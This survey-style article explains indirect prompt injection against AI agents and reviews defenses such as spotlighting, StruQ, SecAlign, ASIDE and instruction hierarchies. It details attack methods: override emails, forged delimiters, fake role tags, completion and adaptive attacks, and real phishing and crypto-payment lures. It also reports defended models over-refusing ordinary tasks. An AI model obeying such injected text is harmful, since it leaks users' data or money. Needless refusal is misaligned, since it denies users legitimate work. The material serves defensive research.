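# Tracking where each instruction in an AI agent's context came from

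## How outside text can take control of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and connects to tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, open a web page, send a message or pay a bill. The model picks the next tool and the program runs it. Most useful jobs require the agent to read text that its user did not write. Someone who can add text to an email or a web page can put instructions there, and the agent may follow them as if they came from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. One response is to track provenance, meaning the source of each piece of text, and have the agent follow instructions only from certain sources. This is difficult because of how text reaches the model.

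### The agent loop

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize recent emails on the progress of "Project X" and send the summary to the user's manager. An agent with email tools would handle the errand roughly like this:

1. The program builds a list of messages. A system message holds the developer's standing instructions and a user message holds the request. Descriptions of the available tools go in as well.
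2. The program joins all of this into a single string and sends it to the model. The model outputs text, which is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call in a fixed format. Here it requests a mailbox search for "Project X".
3. The program recognizes the format, runs the search and appends the result, the text of the matching emails, to the list as a tool message.
4. The program sends the model the whole list again, now longer. The model requests a call to the tool that sends email, with the manager's address and a summary as arguments.
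5. The program sends the email and appends a confirmation. The model writes a closing reply to the user, and the loop ends.

When an agent sends an email, the model only outputs a request for the call. Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for running the call or declining to. In a basic agent, the application runs whatever the model requests.

At each step, the model receives a string called its context, which role tags divide into messages. OpenAI has published harmony, the format that its open-weight gpt-oss models use. Each harmony message has a start marker, the name of a role, a marker that introduces the content, the content itself, and an end marker. The documentation's sample starts with a system message containing the current date, followed by a developer message with instructions and tool definitions, and then a user's question about the weather. It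 ends with the opening of an assistant message, which the model continues.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what each tag is supposed to mean. A user tag marks text from outside that needs a response and may be hostile. An assistant tag marks the model's own earlier output, which it can trust and continue. A tool tag marks outside material that the model should use but never obey.

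### Why the tag does not bind the model

Costa and colleagues add an attack to their example. One of the emails in the search result comes from an outsider, and its text tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and forward the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The program correctly labels the search result as a tool message, but the label is only more tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. The model computes a probability for the next token from all the tokens so far. Both the label and the email's words affect that computation, and what the model learned in training determines which has more influence. No separate component checks the label and stops the model from following instructions in the enclosed text. If the model then generates a valid call to the email tool with the outsider's address in it, a basic agent sends the mail.

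The problem is older than agents. In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when asked to translate a passage, would follow instructions in the passage instead of translating them. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" after SQL injection, which exploits a flaw in programs that use databases. A program with this flaw pastes user input, such as a username, into a database command, so an attacker can enter a "username" that ends the command and starts a destructive one. Programmers fix this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the username to the database separately so that it never interprets the username as a command.

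Willison wanted the same thing for language models, with one parameter for instructions and another for data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had separate fields for the two. That model still followed instructions placed in its data field. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that this kind of fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Marking data, or training models to prioritize instructions over it, imposes a distinction on a technology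 that lacks one. Both can make an attack harder, which is why David C recommends marking, but neither gives the assurance of a parameterized query.

### Injection through a third party

In Goodside's demonstrations, the attacker typed the text into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker with no access to the application plants instructions in material that the application will probably retrieve while working for someone else. The user is honest and usually unaware of the attack. An attacker can put the text on a web page and promote the page in search results, or email it to a person whose assistant processes the inbox. Greshake and colleagues found that web page text hidden from human visitors could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's browser when the sidebar read the page. They also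 described injections in stages, where a short text tells the model to fetch a longer one. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, and the comparison is fair once the model can call tools.

Evidence of real use has followed, though much of it shows attackers still experimenting. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection phrases. Its Gemini model classified the matches, and people checked the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or notes to AI systems about how to summarize a page or whether to crawl it. The few meant to steal data or delete files were crude, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan is weak evidence of how common the attack is overall, because a search for known phrases misses unusual wording and the archive leaves out most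 social media.

Other reports describe attackers who wanted money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a fake documentation page for a Python library that told coding agents to buy a $3 license key by paying into a cryptocurrency wallet. The security company Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four of them made the payment. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a case closer to the Project X errand. The security company Barracuda found phishing emails that contained a lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for any assistant that summarizes the inbox. In one invoice email, hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority item about changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

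Defenders do not describe the problem as close to solved. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not something one solves and moves on from. According to Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, the researcher Ariel Fogel told a security conference in June that models process everything as one token sequence and that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege within it. Willison had explained the problem the same way three years earlier.

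### Whom the threat model trusts

Most work on this attack shares a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the model, the system message and the tool descriptions. They assume the attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, such as an email arriving. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise trust the user, the model and the code that runs the tools, but not the content that tools return, because an adversary may have written it and the agent cannot tell from the text alone.

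These assumptions exclude users who try to talk the model out of its safety rules and tools whose own code or description is malicious. They also exclude mistakes the model makes without an attack, though Costa and colleagues note that a model can misinterpret a user's request and make a harmful tool call even when all the data is trustworthy.

Within these limits, the attacker may want the agent to call a tool the user never asked for, or to call the right tool with the wrong arguments. In the Project X errand, the agent might send an extra email to the outsider, or send the summary to the outsider instead of the manager. The errand also meets all three conditions of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: the agent can access private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. Poireault reports that Fogel considers the trifecta a helpful rule of thumb but not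 a complete defense, because researchers have shown attacks that work with only two of the three conditions.

### Measuring attacks and defenses

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that researchers now commonly use to test defenses. It runs an agent in small simulated worlds, each with its own data and tools that read and change that data. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send money to the attacker's account. Each world and its tasks form a suite, and AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite.

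| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel (hotels, flights, cars) | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has grown since, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs. The attack text goes into placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of tool calls that solve it, so the designers can place the attack text where the agent will look.

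Ordinary code scores each run by checking afterward whether the money moved or the email went out in the simulated world. Some other benchmarks have a language model judge the outcome. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided this because an injection that can hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal in which the agent completes the user's task without causing any side effect the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of those pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

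A low attack success rate means little without a utility figure, because an agent that refuses every request would have a rate of zero. The rate can also be low because the model isn't capable enough to carry out the attack. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often failed at the attacker's task even after they had started following the injected instructions.

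The score also counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes every part of it. One injection task in the Travel suite is to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. It succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, the main model in those tests, although the agent often did one of the two. An average over suites also doesn't show how widely the results vary. Attacks on the same model succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack suite, where the attacker controls much of what the tools return.

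### Fixed attacks and attacks that adapt

The biggest caution about these figures is that they depend on whether the attack is static or adaptive. A static attack uses a fixed set of injection texts, written without regard to the defense under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text against the defense until it works or the budget runs out. Debenedetti and colleagues warned from the start that it is extremely easy to build a defense that stops any one particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, and they included a mild one themselves, which picks the best of four fixed phrasings for each task. That attack alone raised the success rate by another 10%.

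Ma and colleagues automated the process with a system in which a language model rewrites an injection over a few rounds, using only the success rate of earlier versions as feedback. A real attacker could get this feedback, for example by counting how many diverted payments arrive. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, an injection detector called PIGuard blocked every static attack, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Adaptive attacks have also broken twelve published defenses. Static tests can therefore show that a defense is weak, but a defense may pass them only because it has learned what the benchmark's texts look like.

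### Two places to put a defense

Because the model only proposes actions and a program carries them out, a defender can intervene at either point. A model-level defense gives the model a signal about where text came from, and works only if the model acts on that signal. Role tags, extra marks around untrusted text, and training that ranks instructions by source are all model-level defenses. In the Project X errand, such a defense is meant to make the model ignore the outsider's request. A system-level defense uses code outside the model to decide which actions may run, in case the model follows the request. In the errand, the program would block mail to an outside address once an untrusted email is in the context. Information-flow control, the approach of Costa and colleagues, is a systematic version of that rule.

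Ma and colleagues instead divide defenses into three groups: those that restructure the prompt, filters that screen incoming text, and system-level defenses, which in their scheme include some methods that train the model to ignore instructions in data. Those training methods are model-level if defenses are classified by what happens once the model is fooled, because nothing else then blocks the tool call. Filters don't fit well into either the model-level or the system-level category. They judge text by how it looks and keep no record of where it came from.

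Many defenders want to combine model training with safeguards outside the model. Gavish lists training that makes Gemini better at ignoring embedded commands, alongside user confirmation and rules on which tools may follow one another. David C would put more weight on the safeguards outside the model, but their effectiveness depends on their rules. In Poireault's account, Fogel described attacks that were made easier by a list of pre-approved commands, because it already included the commands the attacker needed.

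The Project X errand has the same difficulty. The user's request requires the email tool, which the attacker also wants to use. In 17% of the test cases used by Debenedetti and colleagues, the tools required for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. Removing the email tool would prevent the theft, but also the errand, so the code has to check each call, including who will receive the message and whose text influenced it.

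## Marking which text is data

A developer who wants the model itself to ignore the outsider's request in the Project X errand usually marks the emails as data rather than instructions. This can fail in two ways. An attacker may forge the mark so that untrusted text looks trusted, or the model may follow instructions in the marked text even though the mark is genuine. Researchers have made much more progress on preventing forgery than on getting models to respect genuine marks.

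### Spotlighting

The simplest marks go into the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms. In each, the developer's program alters the untrusted text before the model receives it, and the system message explains the alteration and tells the model not to obey anything in that text. This doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Here are the three forms, applied to the sentence "Project X ships in March."

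| Form | What the model receives | What the system message explains |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | `<<Project X ships in March.>>` | These symbols show where the document begins and ends |
| Datamarking | `Project^X^ships^in^March.` | A caret separates the document's words |
| Encoding | `UHJvamVjdCBYIHNoaXBzIGluIE1hcmNoLg==` | The document is in base64, a standard way of rewriting text with 64 characters |

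Delimiting marks only the beginning and end of the untrusted text. Datamarking adds marks throughout, so the middle of a long email is marked too. Encoding goes further by making the untrusted text look different from everything else in the prompt.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with an injection telling the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. Three OpenAI models, the newest being the June 2023 version of GPT-4, had to summarize the documents or answer questions about them. An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the keyword instead of an answer. If the model wrote a proper summary that mentioned the odd instruction, the attack counted as a failure.

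In one experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 60% of the attacks succeeded. A warning in the system message made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. With datamarking, the rate fell from about 50% to 3.1% for summaries and was 8% for question answering. With encoding, it was 0% for summaries and 1.8% for question answering. The attacks were all static and had one easy goal, so these results are mostly of historical interest now.

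Encoding needs a capable model because the model has to decode the text without a tool while doing the task. When the input was encoded, GPT-4 kept its scores on most of the standard language tests, but GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores fell badly. This makes the 0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo hard to interpret, because a model that can't read a document properly can't follow the instructions hidden in it either. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models. Datamarking did no measurable harm even to GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores.

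Delimiters are easy to forge. An attacker who learns which symbols the developer uses can put the closing symbol in an email, and whatever comes next appears to be outside the document. Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting for this reason. Simple datamarking fails on text without spaces, because the program puts marks only where there were spaces. Hines and colleagues fix this by choosing a new random marker for each request and inserting it at random places between tokens. If the marker has k characters drawn from a set of N, a blind guess is right with probability 1/N^k. For five characters from a set of 20, that is one in 3.2 million.

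How well encoding resists attack depends on the code. ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around at the end, so applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can therefore write an injection in ROT13, and the developer's program will turn it into plain English. Hines and colleagues recommend base64 because an attacker can't control its output this way.

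A careful developer can make the mark hard to forge, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text. Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they don't clearly understand why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a version that inserted a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. Experiments indicated that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, which made the model less likely to react to them, though it could still summarize the email reasonably well. If that is right, the marker works partly by scrambling the attack rather than by identifying where the text came from. An attacker could then look for wording that survives the scrambling, and the defense would probably be weaker against attacks in some languages.

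### Repeating the request

Prompt sandwiching is another easy change to the prompt. The program repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the Project X emails would come between two copies of the instruction to summarize them. Attackers have no mark to forge, but the model also gets no new information about which text is data. Developers just hope it will follow the last instruction it reads. They have some reason to, since injections at the very end of the data tend to work best on undefended models.

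*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested sandwiching against a strong handwritten attack called a completion attack. The injected text contains a fake answer to the user's request followed by a new request, laid out so that the original task appears to be finished. On Llama-7B, a small open model, sandwiching reduced the attack's success rate from 96% to 39%, while plain delimiters around the data reduced it only to 85%.

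The benefit does not carry over reliably to other models. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, compared several additions to the prompt on two models and recorded the success rate of the best of several handwritten attacks:

| Addition to the prompt | Llama-7B | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 51% |
| Warning that someone may try to change the instruction | 78% | 38% |
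| Warning not to obey commands in the data | 79% | 35% |
| Delimiters around the data | 73% | 50% |
| Request repeated after the data | 38% | 55% |
| One worked example of ignoring an injection | 45% | 0.5% |

Sandwiching halved the rate on the older model but had no useful effect on the newer one. The worked example appears to work very well on the newer model, but Hines and colleagues, who saw a similar effect, warn against trusting it. The example and the test attacks both come from tricks researchers already know.

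### Human attackers against spotlighting

A better test is to let people try to beat the defense. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest built around a simulated email assistant. Participants wrote emails meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not asked for. They could see how far each attempt got, revise it and try again, with no penalty for failure. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions.

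Some versions of the assistant used spotlighting, with delimiters around the emails and a short random string in place of each space. Participants knew this, but the organizers did not reveal the system message or the exact marks. The contest therefore mainly tested whether the model obeys the marks, and much less whether an attacker can copy them. The top teams often imitated the chat format's role tags instead, so that part of their email would look like a new message from the user. In the second phase, the organizers stripped such tags from the emails.

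Abdelnabi and colleagues counted what share of the teams that attempted each version eventually beat it. The raw share of successful submissions is misleading because teams practiced on one version and reused what worked on others. In the hardest scenario, the assistant retrieved ten emails and the attacker had to make it send out a figure from one of them. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, 53% of teams beat spotlighting, 32% beat a second language model that screened the emails for injections, and 17% beat all the defenses together.

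Spotlighting appeared to protect Phi-3, a smaller open model, almost perfectly when the context was long, and almost no submission succeeded. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 was not properly processing the complicated formatting, and they treat GPT-4o-mini as the more realistic case because it remained useful. Encoding with GPT-3.5 Turbo has the same problem, since attacks may fail because the model cannot process the text properly. With only two emails in the context, spotlighting seemed to help GPT-4o-mini more than it helped Phi-3.

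GPT-4o-mini was easier to attack when its context was long. Averaged over all the defenses, attacking teams did worst when the assistant read only two emails, even though their email came last, which should have helped. They did better when it read ten. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the position of the attacker's email changed along with the number of emails. But an assistant that searches a mailbox will usually read more than two, so a test on one short document probably overstates how well a defense works.

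### Reserved tokens and a separate channel

Spotlighting still sends instructions and data through the same channel. Hines and colleagues compare this to early telephone networks, where callers could play the control tones themselves until the phone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel.

StruQ goes part of the way toward the separate fields for instructions and data that Willison wanted. The developer supplies the request and the data as separate inputs, and ordinary code called the front end joins them, using reserved tokens to mark where the request, the data and the answer begin. These tokens correspond to particular strings, so the front end deletes those strings from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one string can join the halves of another.

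That stops exact forgeries. Chen and colleagues also tested nine near misses, such as markers with a typo or different capitals. These worked at least 61% of the time on undefended models, but no more than 1% on StruQ. A near miss becomes ordinary tokens, which the model represents quite differently from the reserved ones.

The model still has to learn what the reserved tokens mean. Chen and colleagues started with base models, which can continue text but have had no training in following instructions, and fine-tuned them on a standard collection of requests and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added another request from the collection to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer and fake delimiters before the added request, as in a completion attack. The model is trained to answer only the real request. Since both requests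 come from the same collection, the model can't tell them apart by what they ask for and has to learn to use where they appear.

For the test, Chen and colleagues took 208 tasks and injected a command to print a fixed phrase. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time on either Llama-7B or Mistral-7B. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. The results were much worse when software searched for the attack:

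- Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which another language model keeps rewriting the injection, succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral.
- Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, uses the model's internal calculations to find a string of tokens that pushes it toward the attacker's answer. It succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral.

GCG requires access to the model's weights and about 256,000 queries for each attack, which many real attackers could not manage. Still, it shows that protecting the marks does not ensure that the model obeys them. The front end had removed every reserved token from the attacker's text, so the marks were all genuine, but the model still followed the text more than half the time.

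StruQ also requires the developer to retrain the model. *LTBD* (2026) proposes training only a few delimiter tokens, placed at the boundaries of trusted and untrusted text. In its tests, this method performed much better than defenses that work only through the prompt and was competitive with those that retrain the model.

### Training against the wrong answer

SecAlign keeps the separation between request and data but changes how the model learns to respect it. StruQ's training makes the right answer more likely but does not directly make the attacker's answer less likely. In a classifier with two options, raising the probability of one lowers the probability of the other. A language model has so many possible answers that raising the probability of the right one may barely lower the probability of the attacker's.

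Chen and colleagues therefore show the model both a preferred answer and a rejected one. In their running example, the developer asks for a Python function that performs the task in the data. The data describes a check for prime numbers, but someone has added a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The input, including the added question, is x. The preferred answer, y_w, is the Python function, and the rejected answer, y_l, is a sentence about dinosaurs. A program can build such examples by combining two entries from an ordinary dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or grade answers.

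Training then uses a standard method called direct preference optimization. It starts from a measure of how far training has moved an answer y:

$$
r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)
$$

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before training. If the answer has become more likely, r(y) is positive, and if it has become less likely, r(y) is negative. Training minimizes this loss:

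$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big)
$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a given change counts. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1.

At the start of training the two models are identical, so r is zero for both answers, σ(0) is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training doesn't change the probability of the preferred answer but makes the rejected one e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times less likely, the difference between the two r values is 20. Multiplying it by β gives 2, and the loss falls to about 0.13. Such factors are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. In an experiment on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answers to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to −300 without affecting the preferred answers.

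With the extra push, none of the handwritten attacks worked in tests on five models. The strongest attack found by search succeeded 8% of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 45% for StruQ and 97% with no defense. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures were 1%, 27% and 89%. General answer quality held up, although scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, dropped by two or three points on the two models tested on it.

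Training a model to ignore commands in data seems to have made it better at working with them as text, as it must when a user wants an instruction manual rewritten. Chen and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands, and checked 50 of the answers by hand. The undefended model treated the command as text to rewrite in 16% of cases and the SecAlign model in 52%, which still leaves about half of the commands mishandled.

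Chen and colleagues don't regard SecAlign as a complete defense. It applies only where the request and the data are clearly separate. They tested answer quality with only one legitimate instruction at a time and said they were unsure how SecAlign would perform with several. An agent normally has at least two, one in the system message and one from the user.

### What went wrong in agents

That doubt was justified. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied the recipe to larger models and found that it badly damaged their performance as agents. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the defended model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the model returned an empty answer.

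The cause was that the model had learned a shortcut, which was to ignore whatever instruction came last. It learned this because SecAlign always puts the simulated injection at the end of the data, which is also the end of the input. At the start of an agent's task, the last instruction is the user's own request.

The fix was to place about half of the simulated injections at the beginning of the data, so that position in the input would no longer give them away. Chen and colleagues also gave untrusted data its own role, called "input", separate from the system and user roles. These are their results for Llama 3.3 70B:

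| Measure | Undefended | Injections always at the end | Injections at either end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo, attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP (web browsing), tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| InjecAgent (tool use), attack success | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |

The agent in the middle column has the best security scores but is nearly useless. The model in the last column completes more AgentDojo tasks than the undefended one. This test included no attacks, so the improvement must come from some effect of the training other than resistance to injection.

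A second change was the source of the training answers. SecAlign took them from a dataset written by an old OpenAI model, so training also taught that model's style. Meta SecAlign has the undefended model write them instead. That model answers the clean request to produce the preferred answer, and the injected request on its own to produce the rejected one. With answers from GPT-5, a better writer, the InjecAgent attacks succeeded 28.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% with the undefended model's answers.

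Chen and colleagues assume that the software assembling the input will not let text break out of its role. Meta, which released the trained models, notes in a sample code comment that no special delimiters may appear in the message text. The guarantee against forgery therefore depends on ordinary code enforcing that rule. *SecPO* (2026) starts from the same assumption but points out that an attacker who can't produce the real tag can still write a fake delimiter or a fake response to make the model act as if the data has ended. This blurs the distinction between forging a mark and getting the model to disobey it, since the program still tracks where the data ends correctly and only the model gets it wrong.

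The low attack rates also depended on the kind of attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest against the 70B version of Meta SecAlign, and 32% of the emails triggered an unauthorized tool call, compared with attack success rates below 5% on older benchmarks. Participants had written the emails to beat other models, and nobody revised them for this one. Many read like ordinary work messages, whereas most of the training examples add an unrelated request to a piece of text. Later attacks that researchers adapted to the defense succeeded far more often against spotlighting, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

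### Marks inside the network

All of these marks are tokens, and the model has to carry the information from a tag at the start of an email to every word that follows. An alternative is to mark each word. A model first looks up a long list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token it receives. Normally a word has the same embedding whether it comes from the user or an outsider, so the model must work out the source from context.

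*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second list of numbers that depends on the source. The program assigns each token a level h from 0 to 3, according to who supplied it, and the network receives

$$
e = E^{\text{Tok}}[x] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h]
$$

where the first term is the usual embedding of token x and the second is the same for every token at that level. Training sets the values of both.

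*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed rotation instead of a learned addition. It leaves instruction tokens unchanged, but splits the embedding of each data token into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation adds no parameters to learn. It also preserves the lengths of the data embeddings and the angles between them, so the model can still use what it has learned about the words. Developers can add the rotation to an existing model, but they then have to fine-tune the model to work with the rotated embeddings.

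Forgery is no longer much of a concern with either method, because the attacker supplies only the characters and the program sets their embeddings. No string in an email can undo the rotation. The program still has to label the sources correctly, which is easy for an email client and harder for a chatbot whose users paste documents into their own messages.

To test whether models treat rotated text as data, Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary requests and answers, with no attacks among them. They compared ASIDE with segment embeddings and with a standard model that had special tokens around the data and an explanation in the prompt.

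The main test places an unrelated instruction either in the request, where the model should carry it out, or in the data, where it should not. ASIDE improved the resulting separation score by 12 to 44 percentage points over the standard model, depending on the model. Segment embeddings brought no consistent improvement. On four sets of indirect injections, the average success rates with the standard model and with ASIDE were:

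| Attack set | Standard | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ attacks, in distribution | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ attacks, out of distribution | 45% | 36% |

The averages combine very different results. On the in-distribution StruQ attacks, Qwen3 8B fell from 47% to 8%, while Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 43% to 41%. These rates are well above what StruQ achieves on handwritten attacks, but StruQ's training includes such attacks, unlike ASIDE's. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining the rotation with other defenses, which seems sensible because it addresses a different part of the problem.

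ASIDE also examines why rotation works better than adding segment embeddings. Under both methods, a simple classifier reading the network's internal values could perfectly distinguish instruction tokens from data tokens at the first layer. In later layers, the signal from segment embeddings faded to roughly the level of a standard model, while the signal from rotation stayed stronger. In another experiment, injected text that ASIDE would normally rotate was given ordinary instruction embeddings, and the model followed the injection almost twice as often, even though the words were identical. This is good evidence that the improvement comes at least partly from the mark itself, not just from the fine-tuning.

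The rotation experiments all involved a single exchange, with one instruction and one piece of data. Zverev and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work. An agent would need the method to handle these, because after the first tool call its context also contains the model's own earlier output, which may quote the outsider's email and isn't clearly an instruction or data.

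## Ranking instructions by their source

StruQ and SecAlign divide the model's input into a request, which the model should obey, and data, which it should not. An agent's context is harder to divide. The developer and the user both give legitimate instructions, and these can conflict, as when a developer forbids email to outside addresses and a user asks the agent to send one. Some of the documents an agent reads also contain instructions that the user wants it to follow. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources, and model developers train the model to follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict.

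### The original proposal

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full privileges. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different rights. Wallace and colleagues wanted models to treat text similarly, ranking system messages first, user messages second and tool output last.

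The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it shares the goals and rules of the instructions above it. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. If a developer sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a user's request that it speak Spanish is aligned. An order to sell a car for $1 is misaligned, and so is a question about the Navier-Stokes equation, because physics has nothing to do with selling cars. The model should ignore misaligned instructions where it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

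To create training examples for aligned instructions, Wallace and colleagues split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed them at different ranks. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the highest rank. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to give the answer it would have given without the lower-ranked instruction. This worked much better than describing the ranking in the system message. The training improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's robustness to attacks by up to 63%, but the model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. That model is long out of date, but OpenAI still uses the framework.

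In the original proposal, the application's developer wrote the system message. OpenAI now reserves system messages for its own rules and has added a developer role below them, so the ranking is now system, developer, user, tool.

### The rule, step by step

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, turn this order into a procedure. It starts with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and goes down the roles from the most trusted to the least. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role. Then

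$$
B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

The model keeps a role's constraint only if at least one response satisfies both it and every constraint it has already kept. Otherwise, the model drops the constraint and moves on to the next role.

Suppose a user asks an agent to choose a weekday for a Project X meeting, and three sources restrict the choice:

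| Source | Days allowed | Days left after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Any weekday | Monday to Friday |
| Developer | Monday or Tuesday | Monday, Tuesday |
| User | Tuesday or Wednesday | Tuesday |
| Colleague's email, read with a tool | Monday or Wednesday | Tuesday |

Any two of the restrictions have a day in common, but no day satisfies all three. By the time the agent gets to the email, only Tuesday is left. The email would rule out Tuesday, so the agent drops the email's restriction and books that day. If the email ranked above the user, the agent would book Monday.

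The procedure removes only instructions that conflict with others, which leaves a security gap. Suppose the email also asks the agent to copy the invitation to an outside address. The agent can do that and still book Tuesday, so on a literal reading of the rule it should comply. The outsider's request in the original Project X errand is similar, since an agent can forward a private email and still send the manager a summary. Wallace and colleagues close the gap by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned. A defender could also read every user request as forbidding side effects the user didn't ask for. Either way, the model has to judge what the user would have wanted, which it can't determine from the ranking alone.

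### Documents the user wants followed

The simplest fix would be to ignore every instruction in tool output. Wallace and colleagues trained their model this way, assuming that any instruction it encountered while browsing or using tools was misaligned. They presented this as a limitation of their first version. By their definition, an instruction to click a link for a basketball score is aligned if the user wants the score. They also warned that a model that never followed lower-ranked instructions would resist injection but become much worse at following instructions in general.

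The problem is common in programming, where many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md with directions for coding agents. A user who asks for a new feature expects the agent to follow those directions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, deals with this through delegation. In the October 2025 version, tool output has no authority by default, but an instruction from a higher-ranked source can give it some. The user may do this explicitly, by asking the agent to follow the steps on a page, or implicitly, by asking for work on a project that contains an AGENTS.md file.

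Delegation gives attackers another opportunity. In one of the document's examples, a user asks the agent to follow the IT department's new security procedures on an internal wiki. An attacker has added steps to the page that turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user to confirm. The role tag doesn't help, because the real and planted steps arrive in the same tool message and the user has delegated authority to the whole page. The model has to detect the attack from the requests themselves, which an IT department would be unlikely to make. A more ordinary-looking step would presumably be harder to catch.

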